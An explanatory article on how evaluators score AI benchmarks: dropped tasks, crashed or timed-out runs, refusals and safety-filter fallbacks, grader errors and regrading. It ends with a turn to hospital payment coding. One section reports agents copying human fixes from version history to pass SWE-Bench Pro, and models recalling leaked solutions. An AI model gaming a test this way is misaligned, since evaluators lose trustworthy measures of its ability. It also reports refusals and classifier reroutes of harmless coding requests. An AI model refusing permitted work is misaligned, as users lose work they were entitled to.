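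A shared list of removed tasks can still favour the developer who compiled it. If the developer removes tasks on sites that blocked its own agent, most of them will be tasks that agent failed, but a rival with a better connection may have passed some of them. Publishing the list with a reason for each removal lets other people run the missing tasks themselves. Browser Use and Skyvern published their lists. Google did not disclose even the number of tasks it removed for Project Mariner, so nobody can use its score to calculate the range of possible scores on the full set.

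Evidence for each removal would also help. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 public tasks from another live-web benchmark, WebRetriever, and found 13 in which the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition. The paper suggests storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer. An auditor could then compare the screenshot with the current page to check whether the task had gone out of date.

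Finally, earlier scores need recalculating when the set of tasks changes. Akkil and colleagues recommend that a benchmark formally drop any task that has become impossible and update all previous results. Recalculating is simple if developers have published the result for each task, as Skyvern and Aime did. Together those two removed at most 24 tasks, so anyone could compare them on at least 619 that both attempted, though any differences in task wording would remain. If the original runs no longer fit the current test, the evaluator has to rerun the systems. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models after a major upgrade in February 2026, and its default chart now shows only results from the new version.

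Older systems look worse than they were unless they are rescored on the reduced task set. Agent-E passed about 471 of 643 tasks (73.2%) in 2024. Browser Use later removed 55 of those tasks and scored 89.1% on the remaining 588. If Agent-E failed all 55, it would have scored 80.1% on the same 588 tasks, and Browser Use's lead would shrink from 15.9 points to 9.0. Steel.dev's leaderboard still ranks the two agents by their original scores.

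## Runs that end without an answer that can be graded

Even on valid items, some runs end without an answer that can be graded. The evaluator can count such a run as a failure, drop it, run it again or report it separately.

Suppose a system passes 270 of 500 runs, fails 180 and produces no gradable answer in the other 50. Counting the 50 as fails gives 54%, and dropping them gives 60%. Rerunning them gives anything from 54% to 64%, depending on how many pass. Rerunning them raises the score more than dropping them does only if the reruns pass more often than the graded runs did. If the evaluator reports the 50 separately, readers can work out the first two figures.

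Each choice also changes what the score measures.

| How the run ended | Count a fail | Drop the run | Run it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or network error | The system on this evaluator's equipment | Success on runs the equipment completed | The system on working equipment, if the fault was external |
| Time or token limit | Success within the budget | Success on tasks the system finishes in time | Success with a second budget |
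| CAPTCHA or site block | What a user with this connection would get | Success on sites that admit the agent | Skill at the task once the agent gets in |
| Refusal by the model | Correct answers to all requests | Accuracy on requests it accepts | Accuracy when a user asks again |
| Block by a safety filter | The filtered model alone | Accuracy on requests the filter allows | The product with a substitute model, if another model answers |
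| Abstention | Correct answers to all questions | Accuracy when the system chooses to answer | Accuracy when pressed to answer |
| Unreadable output | Ability that includes following the format | Accuracy of the readable answers | Ability with a second try at the format |

### Machine and network errors

By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, stops the whole evaluation at the first error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. An evaluator can change this setting, for example to tolerate errors in up to 10% of runs. Inspect then leaves the runs with errors out of the score and displays a warning.

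UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs. One answer is correct, one is incorrect, one run hits an error during scoring, and in the last an AI grader returns an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports 50% because it counts only the first two runs. Dividing by all four would give 25%. With another setting, Inspect grades whatever a system produced before crashing, so crashed runs are included in the denominator.

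Anyone who drops crashed runs assumes that they would have passed as often as the others. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives evidence against this. While running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands, Anthropic noticed that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of equipment errors. Its system stopped any run as soon as the run exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the official leaderboard's system allowed runs to exceed it briefly.

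Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six memory and processor limits, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. Equipment errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed, and the difference could easily have been chance. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding all crashed runs under the strict limit would have multiplied the score by about 1.06, which would raise a score of 60% to 63.7%, even though preventing most of the crashes did not clearly improve the score.

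Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A memory crash can therefore result from the model's choice of method as well as from the equipment.

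The score rose by six points between the strictest and loosest settings. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under three points unless the set-ups are documented and match. Its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the leaderboard's maintainers tested it and 83% when Anthropic did, with the same testing software and reasoning setting.

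### Time and token limits

Evaluators limit how long a system can work, how many steps it can take, or how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can process. Inspect still grades a run that reaches a limit, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. The score therefore measures what the system can do within those limits.

Dropping timed-out runs would usually raise the score by close to the maximum possible amount, because slow runs tend to be failures. Akkil and colleagues found that web agents took much longer on tasks they ultimately failed. In their test, Operator's runs lasted from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes. Rerunning only the timeouts under a looser limit also raises the score, but it gives the hardest items more time than the rest.

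A run can time out for reasons other than the system being tested. Anthropic's staff noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. Inspect has a "working limit" that excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a failed request. Testing software can also cause timeouts. In one comparison, Anthropic found 2.7 times as many timeouts with Terminus-2, a program that passes a model's commands to the computer, as with mini-SWE-agent, because of the way Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish. Anthropic switched to mini-SWE-agent for its published scores.

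Readers need to know the time and hardware limits to interpret a score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists them for a harder programming test: 100 minutes for the agent, another 100 minutes for the grading tests, and eight processors and 16 GB of memory per task.

### Retrying only the failures

A system with a 60% chance of passing each item on any run passes about 300 of 500 items. If the evaluator reruns only the 200 failures, about 120 of those pass, and the score rises to 420 out of 500, or 84%. A second round of retries would raise it to 93.6%. In general, a system with a chance p of passing each item on any run reaches a score of 1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1) after r rounds of retrying its failures.

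The system has not improved, because rerunning all 500 items and averaging the results would still give about 60%. The 84% is the chance of at least one success in two tries. That figure is useful if users can recognise a failure and try again, but it is misleading when compared with a rival's score from single runs.

Retries raise a score only if results vary from run to run. If the system always passed the same 300 items and always failed the other 200, retrying would add nothing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measured this variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two sets of agent software. Scores based on one run per item varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model's output most repeatable.

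That figure gives a rough idea of how much selective retrying could add. If an item has probability p of passing, retrying it once after a failure adds p(1 − p) passes on average, which is also the variance of the item's result in a single run. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items is 7.5 items, so the variance is about 56. Retrying every failure once would therefore add about 56 passes, or 11 points. The estimate assumes that results vary independently across items. If a slow server affects many items at once, the true gain would be smaller.

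Retrying only the runs that ended in machine errors is easier to defend. Suppose a system would pass 300 of 500 runs, or 60%, if none crashed. If 50 runs crash at random, rerunning them brings the score back to about 60%. But if all 50 crashes occur among the 200 runs that would have failed, and each rerun has a 60% chance of passing, the retries add about 30 passes and raise the score to about 66%.

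UK AISI also warns that if evaluators retry failed runs, a bug in an agent that appears only with certain kinds of input will give those items more attempts than the rest. It advises evaluators to check whether retried runs have different results from the others. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect does not retry runs by default, and it stores the original errors when an evaluator switches retries on. In a guide from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, the evaluator instead leaves runs with errors out of the log and then reruns those examples into the same experiment. The finished log may therefore not show that a first attempt failed.

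### CAPTCHAs and blocked sites

Websites often stop automated visitors with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or with a limit on how many requests a visitor can make. Akkil and colleagues compared how 11 published WebVoyager results handled these obstacles. The developers of Wilbur, an early web agent, counted blocked runs as failures, and so did the developers of Agent-E for both of its results. For the other eight results, Akkil and colleagues could not establish how blocked runs were counted.

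Counting a block as a failure gives the lowest score, so Wilbur's 53% and Agent-E's 73.2% may be lower than they would have been under a rival's rule. The rule is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often the agent will finish a job, but it is a weaker measure of how well the agent uses a website once it gets in. Akkil and colleagues add that it is unrealistic, and ethically doubtful, to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own.

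Their revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has three rules:

- A person may step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires.
- The evaluator may retry a run only if the failure clearly has an external cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a request limit or a temporary outage.
- The evaluator may not retry after the agent's own mistakes in reasoning, execution or navigation, including system errors and bugs in the agent.

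The last rule is stricter than some software settings. Inspect treats a bug in the agent's code as an error, so an evaluator who tolerates errors would drop the run, and one who allows retries would repeat it. Under the Emergence rules, the run counts as a failure. This is fairer to developers whose agents don't crash, and it removes an incentive to leave crashes unfixed.

Someone still has to decide which causes are clearly external, because an agent that sends requests too quickly may trigger a site's rate limit itself. Since the rules allow help and retries for external blocks, such blocks probably explain little of Operator's fall from 87% to 68.6% on the revised benchmark.

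### Refusals and safety filters

A model can decline a request itself, or a separate program called a classifier can block it. When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the evaluator receives a normal response marked as a refusal, not an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Inspect then normally grades the run, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* points out that the result is usually zero and looks the same as a real failure. An evaluator can instead set Inspect to treat refusals as errors. If the evaluation also tolerates errors, this setting removes refusals from the denominator.

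The evaluator can also send a blocked request to a second model, called a fallback. Vals AI, a company that tests models, did this with Fable 5.1, then calculated a second score that counted every run that used the fallback as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores and the number of runs affected, so readers can calculate the score with those runs excluded.

| Test | Runs with fallback help | Score with fallback | Helped runs counted as fails | Helped runs dropped |
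|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The same runs on SRE Bench produce three scores, and the highest is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8% score is calculated from the 67 runs that needed no help. Those runs may have had easier tasks, so it would not be fair to compare that score with a rival's score on all 262.

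The effect was also large for the earlier Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI measured 93.18% with the fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked 94th. The fallback model therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. Dropping the refused questions from the total would give a score of at least 89%.

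Anthropic's June 2026 system card states that Fable 5's scores use the fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through 20.9% of runs. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. If Anthropic had counted the rerouted runs as failures, Fable 5's score would have been between 63.4% and 79.1%. For ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its code, Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score because the filters block the central task. For GPQA Diamond, it gave only Mythos 5's score, 94.1%.

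To keep the comparison even, Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, also scored other models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. With the rerouted tasks included, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%.

Evaluators can't always tell from the questions alone which tasks a model will refuse. LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. These refusals typically followed four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output, according to *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. Dropping such runs also removes any mistakes the model had already made.

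A filter can change after a test. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, the model scored 54.8% on the coding test APEX-SWE, about ten points below its June result, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*. Mercor, which runs the test, attributes the fall to the classifier rerouting more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. The fallback model can also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Reports of scores that include fallback answers therefore need to give the test date and name the fallback model.

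### Abstentions and empty answers

A system may abstain by saying it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 70 right. Counting abstentions as failures puts the second system ahead, 70% to 54%. Dropping them puts the first ahead, 90% to 70%. Counting abstentions as failures rewards guessing, because a guess can only help, while dropping them rewards answering only the easiest questions. Reporting the share of questions answered beside both scores lets readers detect either strategy.

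Inspect has a separate label for runs in which the model produced nothing to grade, but it scores them as zero. If the evaluator runs each item several times, the default averaging removes the label, so the final results don't distinguish missing answers from wrong ones.

An empty answer can also be correct, as it sometimes is in GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces links through a large network. The published scoring formula gave a correct empty list zero, but Anthropic gives it full marks and discloses the change.

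### Output that the grader cannot read

Many graders use a short program to find the answer in a model's text, for example by looking for a letter in brackets. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented errors in their own tests of safety benchmarks. In one test, they ran the model Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Their program could extract an answer from only 44% of the responses, and it counted the other 56% as wrong.

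Under that rule the model could not score above 44%, even if every readable answer was right. Dropping the unreadable answers would have multiplied its score by 2.27, but the new score would have measured accuracy on only 88 questions. If half of those 88 answers had been right, for example, the score would have risen from 22% to 50%, while the full-set range would have been 22% to 78%. A reader would have learned little about the model's accuracy on the whole set from either score.

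Li and colleagues then stopped extracting answers from text and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. Qwen scored 48.5%, above the old ceiling. The researchers had also switched to a different version of the questions, so the change in method may not explain the whole difference.

Rewording a question could also change how often the program found an answer. Li and colleagues wanted to measure whether rewording changed the model's behaviour, but their results partly reflected how well the program extracted answers. They propose a minimum of 95% readable answers for any test that extracts answers this way. At that level, unreadable answers can widen the full-set range by no more than five points.

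Inspect marks an answer wrong if the tested model does not follow the requested format. If an AI grader returns a verdict that the software cannot read, Inspect excludes the run, because the error is in the grader's output. That is sensible, but the exclusions could still favour one system if its answers lead to unreadable verdicts more often than a rival's.

Inspect reports how many items it left unscored, but this count can be too low when items are run more than once. If a model answers an item correctly the first time and the grader's verdict is unreadable the second time, the default average for that item is 100%. Inspect then counts the item as scored, and the missing verdict appears only in the log of the individual run.

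## Re-marking failed items as correct

Graders also return clear verdicts that are wrong. If an evaluator rereads only the failed runs and changes every false fail to a pass, the score may still be too high, because any false passes remain. The size of the error depends on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

### The arithmetic of checking only the failures

Let t be the share of runs in which the system truly succeeded, a the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly fails, and b the share of wrong answers that it wrongly passes. The first score is

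t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

The first term is the correct answers that passed, and the second is the wrong answers that passed. A reviewer who rereads every fail and makes no mistakes recovers the missing correct answers, so the score becomes

t + (1 − t)b.

This is never lower than t, and it is higher whenever the grader has marked any wrong answers as correct. Suppose a system answers 300 of 500 items correctly, and the grader marks 10% of the correct answers as wrong and 10% of the wrong answers as correct.

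| Verdicts checked | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 20 | 58% |
| Fails only | 300 | 20 | 64% |
| Passes only | 270 | 0 | 54% |
| Both | 300 | 0 | 60% |

In this example the review makes the score less accurate, moving it from two points too low to four points too high. The original error was smaller because the 30 false fails and 20 false passes partly cancelled out. Checking only the fails makes a score more accurate only if there are more than twice as many false fails as false passes.

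Re-marking failed items also distorts comparisons between systems. If two systems each have a true success rate of 60%, and only one developer rereads its failures, that developer's system leads by 64% to 58%.

The bias is smaller for stronger systems because they give fewer wrong answers for the grader to pass. With the same error rates, a system with a true success rate of 90% scores 91%, and one with a true rate of 20% scores 28%.

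These figures assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the example, 180 of the 210 fails are real. A lenient reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of those 180 adds nine more passes and raises the score to 65.8%.

### Browser Use's corrections

Browser Use, the web agent that scored 89.1% on WebVoyager after its developers removed 55 tasks, also had its results reviewed in a one-sided way, which its developers disclosed. Zunic says the benchmark's usual AI judge "is not good", so the team let the judge answer "unknown" when it was unsure. People then reviewed the runs marked "unknown" or "failed" and corrected the verdicts. Zunic mentions no review of the runs the judge had passed.

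A person reviewing the unknowns can mark each one as a pass or a fail, and Zunic reports both outcomes, so the review isn't one-sided in itself. It may even have reduced the bias, because some doubtful passes probably went to a person instead of being counted automatically.

Zunic doesn't report how many verdicts changed, so readers can't work out the score under the original verdicts. They also can't tell how many of the roughly 522 passes were false. If 5% were, the score on the same 586 tasks would be 84.6%. Zunic lists making the manual labels more transparent as future work.

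There is some evidence that AI judges wrongly pass runs more often than they wrongly fail them. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared experts' verdicts on web agents' runs with those of a GPT-4o judge and of rule-based graders, which check things like the final web address or a database record. The AI judge tended to overestimate success rates, while the rule-based graders consistently underestimated them. The judge and most of the tasks differed from Browser Use's, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it indicates that passes most need checking.

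Checking the fails can be more useful when the grader is rule-based. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that people judged 83.8% of the runs these graders passed to be successes, and that the graders passed only 55.9% of all successful runs. For every 100 true successes, they passed about 56 and added about 11 false passes, for a total of 67. Correcting only the wrong fails would raise the total to 111, which is still too high but much closer to 100.

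### How often a fail is wrong

The case for re-marking depends on false fails being common, and several audits have found them. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, in which agents operated websites, office software or a whole desktop. Two AI models independently labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' answers or each other's.

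Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 of these runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader marked it as failed. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, out of a forum's top ten posts about books. The other seven runs involved broken tasks. One asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and another ended at a search-engine error followed by a CAPTCHA.

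Only the 16 false fails, 10.7% of the total, should be changed to passes. Nobody completed the seven broken tasks, so those could be excluded or repaired. If a system scored 60%, re-marking 10.7% of its fails as passes would raise its score to 64.3%, and also dropping the broken tasks would raise it to 65.5%.

The 15.3% is an average over very different graders. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in a business database. They found five in 23 runs on WebArena, where the grader had rejected acceptable answers. These samples are small, so the figures for individual benchmarks are rough.

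The labels also depended on who did the reviewing. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the four sets of reviewers put the share of wrong verdicts at between 7.7% and 20.2%. Those runs included every one on which the two models had disagreed, so they were harder than average. The labels also changed with the evidence available. Without screenshots, one AI model found eight false fails instead of 14, and the other found six instead of 10.

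Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and say they can't estimate false passes. Their audit shows that fail verdicts need checking, but not whether the five benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

Answer keys can be wrong too, and on a small benchmark a single wrong verdict matters. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, so each verdict was worth two percentage points. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, or 49 of 50.

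One-sided review, which checks only the answers that disagree with the key, probably does little harm on a test like this. A wrong answer passes only if the key contains the same wrong answer, and different mistakes in a long calculation rarely give the same result. But if a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution, its answer will pass and the reviewer will never see it.

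Other physics benchmarks contain many errors in their questions or answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded results on six benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases they audited to the benchmarks. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, grader mistakes were more common than benchmark errors. The experts excluded flawed items from four benchmarks and repaired them where possible in the other two. For the first four, the scores before and after the audit therefore cover different questions, and the change in score reflects both re-marking and exclusion.

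### OpenAI's two audits of programming tests

OpenAI has published two large audits of programming benchmarks. In February 2026 it reported on 138 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its older model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests passed only repairs written in a particular way. One item from the code checker pylint involves making better use of Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A system that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. One SymPy item describes a single fault in a function,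 but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 often failed. That is about 82 items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 items that OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones. Choosing items this way works well for finding false fails but poorly for finding false passes, because o3 is likely to have passed items with weak tests.

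A failed answer to a flawed item may still be wrong. For example, a patch can use a function name that the test doesn't accept and also fail to fix the fault. An evaluator therefore has to examine the patch before re-marking the run as correct.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, as a replacement, and later audited its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) broken. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

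This audit, unlike the earlier one, had a category for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers, and in 4.1% (about 30) according to the agent-assisted review. Some of the broken tasks therefore raise scores instead of lowering them. A developer who treated all the broken tasks as unfair to its model and re-marked the failures as correct would still be counting those incomplete repairs as passes.

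### Regrading the same answers in both directions

Two studies have regraded the answers of leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, one starting from answers marked as failed and the other from those marked as passed. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that require details the issue doesn't specify. Two AI judges from different companies flagged 117 of the 500 items. One flagged item concerns a date-selection form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. To resolve the issue as written, the form only has to stop crashing, but the test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0".

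Another AI step then loosened the flagged tests without access to any system's answer. The original code still had to fail each new set of tests, and the human repair had to pass it. Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 top entries on the public leaderboard, and 61% passed. Counting these as successes would add 33 to 60 solved items to each entry, with a median of 45, and change the rank of 28 entries.

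Some of those patches probably passed because the tests had become too weak. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu made the AI loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that newly passed came from five items. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. They therefore describe the 33 to 60 extra items as an upper limit. When they allowed the AI to leave tests alone, it left all the unflagged ones unchanged, but it was the same model as one of the judges, so this result was partly a repeat of that judge's assessment.

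In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead used AI to write stricter tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong repairs and adding tests to catch them. They then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, drawn from 30 leading entries. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one item, the code has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

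Stricter tests can also reject correct answers. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 items by hand and found 53 in which the new tests were tied too closely to the human repair. They corrected those tests before calculating the final results. Even without the 53 items, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches.

Putting the two studies together gives a rough idea of what one-sided review does to a leading entry's score.

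| Verdicts checked | Average score of the 30 entries |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Fails only | About 82.6% |
| Passes only | 59.0% |
| Both | About 68% |

The first and third rows come from Yu and colleagues' counts. The others add Aggarwal and Hu's median gain of 45 items, or nine points. The two lists of 30 entries may differ slightly. Some patches that pass the loosened tests might also fail stricter ones, which would lower the last figure. If Yu and colleagues' smaller count of rejected patches is more accurate, the last figure would be about 71%. In either case, checking only the failed items moves the average score away from the corrected one.

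Whether a pass is "false" also depends on the standard. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) studied patches written by agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and found that project maintainers would reject about half of those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. These rejections aren't all grading errors, because maintainers can reject a working patch for other reasons and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. A reviewer who judged passing patches by the maintainers' standard and failing patches by the benchmark's would introduce a different kind of bias.

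In an audit that VentureBeat described in May 2026, the startup Datacurve checked both passes and fails on SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random, collected three runs of each from ten set-ups of leading models, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. It reported that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong answers 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and that about a third of all verdicts were wrong.

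Those three figures are consistent only if 8.5% and 24% are shares of all the runs. On that reading, the benchmark's average score was 15.5 points too low. Correcting only the false fails would make it 8.5 points too high, which is still an improvement, because false fails outnumber false passes by almost three to one. Yu and colleagues' results imply that the same correction would make scores on SWE-bench Verified less accurate, so auditors can't know whether rereading the fails improves a score's accuracy unless they also sample the passes.

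Datacurve released the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. An AI model made the judgements, and there were only about 90 runs per model. But Datacurve published its tasks and all the runs, so others can check them.

### "Impossible" items that models later passed

Reviewers sometimes go further and call an item impossible, which would justify dropping it for every system. Auditors can check this claim against other systems' results. If k of a benchmark's N items are impossible, no system can score above (N − k)/N. A higher score means that some of the "impossible" labels were wrong or that a system had information it wasn't supposed to have.

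OpenAI described the 82 flawed items in SWE-bench Verified as "extremely difficult or impossible". If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. By September 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard listed seven models at 95% or above, with Claude Opus 5 first at 97%. Opus 5 failed only 15 items, so even if all 15 were among OpenAI's 82, it passed the other 67.

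The same check casts doubt on a strict reading of "broken" in SWE-Bench Pro, under which a broken task can be passed only if its tests are weak. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken in this sense, the highest possible score would be about 75%. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%.

Leaked solutions are one explanation, since the repairs in SWE-bench Verified are public and models may have seen them in training. One item's tests need a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. While working on that item, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some repairs from memory. Later models could also have learned the missing names `get_annotation` and `edit_only` from OpenAI's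 audit, which prints them.

To measure how much models remembered, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, without the code, and had experts check its replies for details it hadn't been given. Each model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the items, and recalled parts of the actual repair or tests on more than 18% (at least 90 items).

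Chen and colleagues then renamed, reordered and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes didn't lower scores on newer items, written after the models' release. This suggests that familiarity with the code had helped the models on the older items, and that the changes hadn't simply made the tasks harder.

Mistaken labels are the other explanation. A test that rejects some correct answers still accepts others, and a system may pick the required name or wording by following the project's habits or by luck. On the 117 items that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, the 30 leading entries succeeded 31% of the time on average. Their two judges also flagged four items that nearly every leading entry had passed, apparently because most systems make the same choice as the human programmer.

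Reviewers also disagree about how many items are flawed. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) hand-checked 40 items that none of five leading entries had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They were deliberately strict, and even counted an item as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, whereas OpenAI's 82 items alone make up 16.4% of it.

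Both explanations probably account for some of the passes. Memory is the more convincing explanation where the tests need an arbitrary name, and there is direct evidence of it for `edit_only`. But Chen and colleagues tested weaker models than those at the top of the Vals AI list. They also measured recall across the whole benchmark rather than on OpenAI's 82 items, so their results can't show how many of Opus 5's 67 or more passes came from memory.

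In either case, "impossible" was the wrong label for most of the 82, though many may still be poor tests of skill. The label can change a score substantially. Vals AI lists GPT-5.2 at 75.8%, or 379 passes. If these include the 31 "almost impossible" items, and all 31 are among the 82, dropping the 82 would raise the score to 83.3% (348 of 418), while keeping all 500 items and re-marking the other 51 as passes would raise it to 86% (430 of 500). Yet later models passed most of those items under the original tests.

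### Passes voided for cheating

Re-marking can also lower a score when an evaluator cancels a pass because of how the system obtained it. Datacurve's audit found many such passes on SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark gave each system a copy of the project with its full version history, which included the human-written fix. Some systems found the fix with ordinary history commands and copied it into their own patch.

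According to VentureBeat, Datacurve's AI judge marked more than 12% of the reviewed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and by Claude Opus 4.6 as "cheated", compared with about 1% of runs by Gemini models and none by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The marked runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. Counting them as fails would therefore lower each Claude model's score by more than 12 points and leave the two GPT models' scores unchanged.

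A copied repair is not a false pass, because the code is correct. The objection to counting it is that the score is supposed to measure whether the system can write the repair itself. VentureBeat notes that some people might call the same behaviour resourcefulness. An evaluator who wants to void such passes therefore needs a rule about which sources systems may use, and should apply it to every system in the comparison.

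The evaluator can count a cancelled pass as a fail, drop it or run the item again, as with runs that end without a gradable answer. Suppose a system passes 67 of 100 runs but copied the answer in 12 of those passes. Its score becomes 55% if the 12 count as fails, 62.5% if they are dropped, and between 55% and 67% if the items are run again. Only a rerun without the version history tests whether the system could have solved those items unaided.

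Results can be voided for copying only if the copying leaves a trace. The record of a run shows any command that opens the version history, but a system that remembers the repair from training may write it without running such a command. GPT-5.2's reasoning happened to mention Django's version history. Without that remark, a reviewer would have seen only a correct patch. DeepSWE prevents systems from looking up the repair in the version history by giving them a copy of the code without the later changes.

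## How hospital coding changes case-based payments

Hospitals also classify their own cases. In many countries, a hospital's payment for a patient depends on the diagnoses it reports, so reporting a different diagnosis can raise the payment without any change in care. Economists have measured this effect across millions of hospital stays.

Under case-based payment, an insurer pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, based on the stay's category. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, adopted this system in the 1980s to control costs. Before then, hospitals could recover whatever they spent. Now a hospital gains money if treatment costs less than the fixed payment and loses money if it costs more. Most industrialised European countries pay hospitals in a similar way, according to *NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Pitkäranta,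 2025).

### From chart to payment

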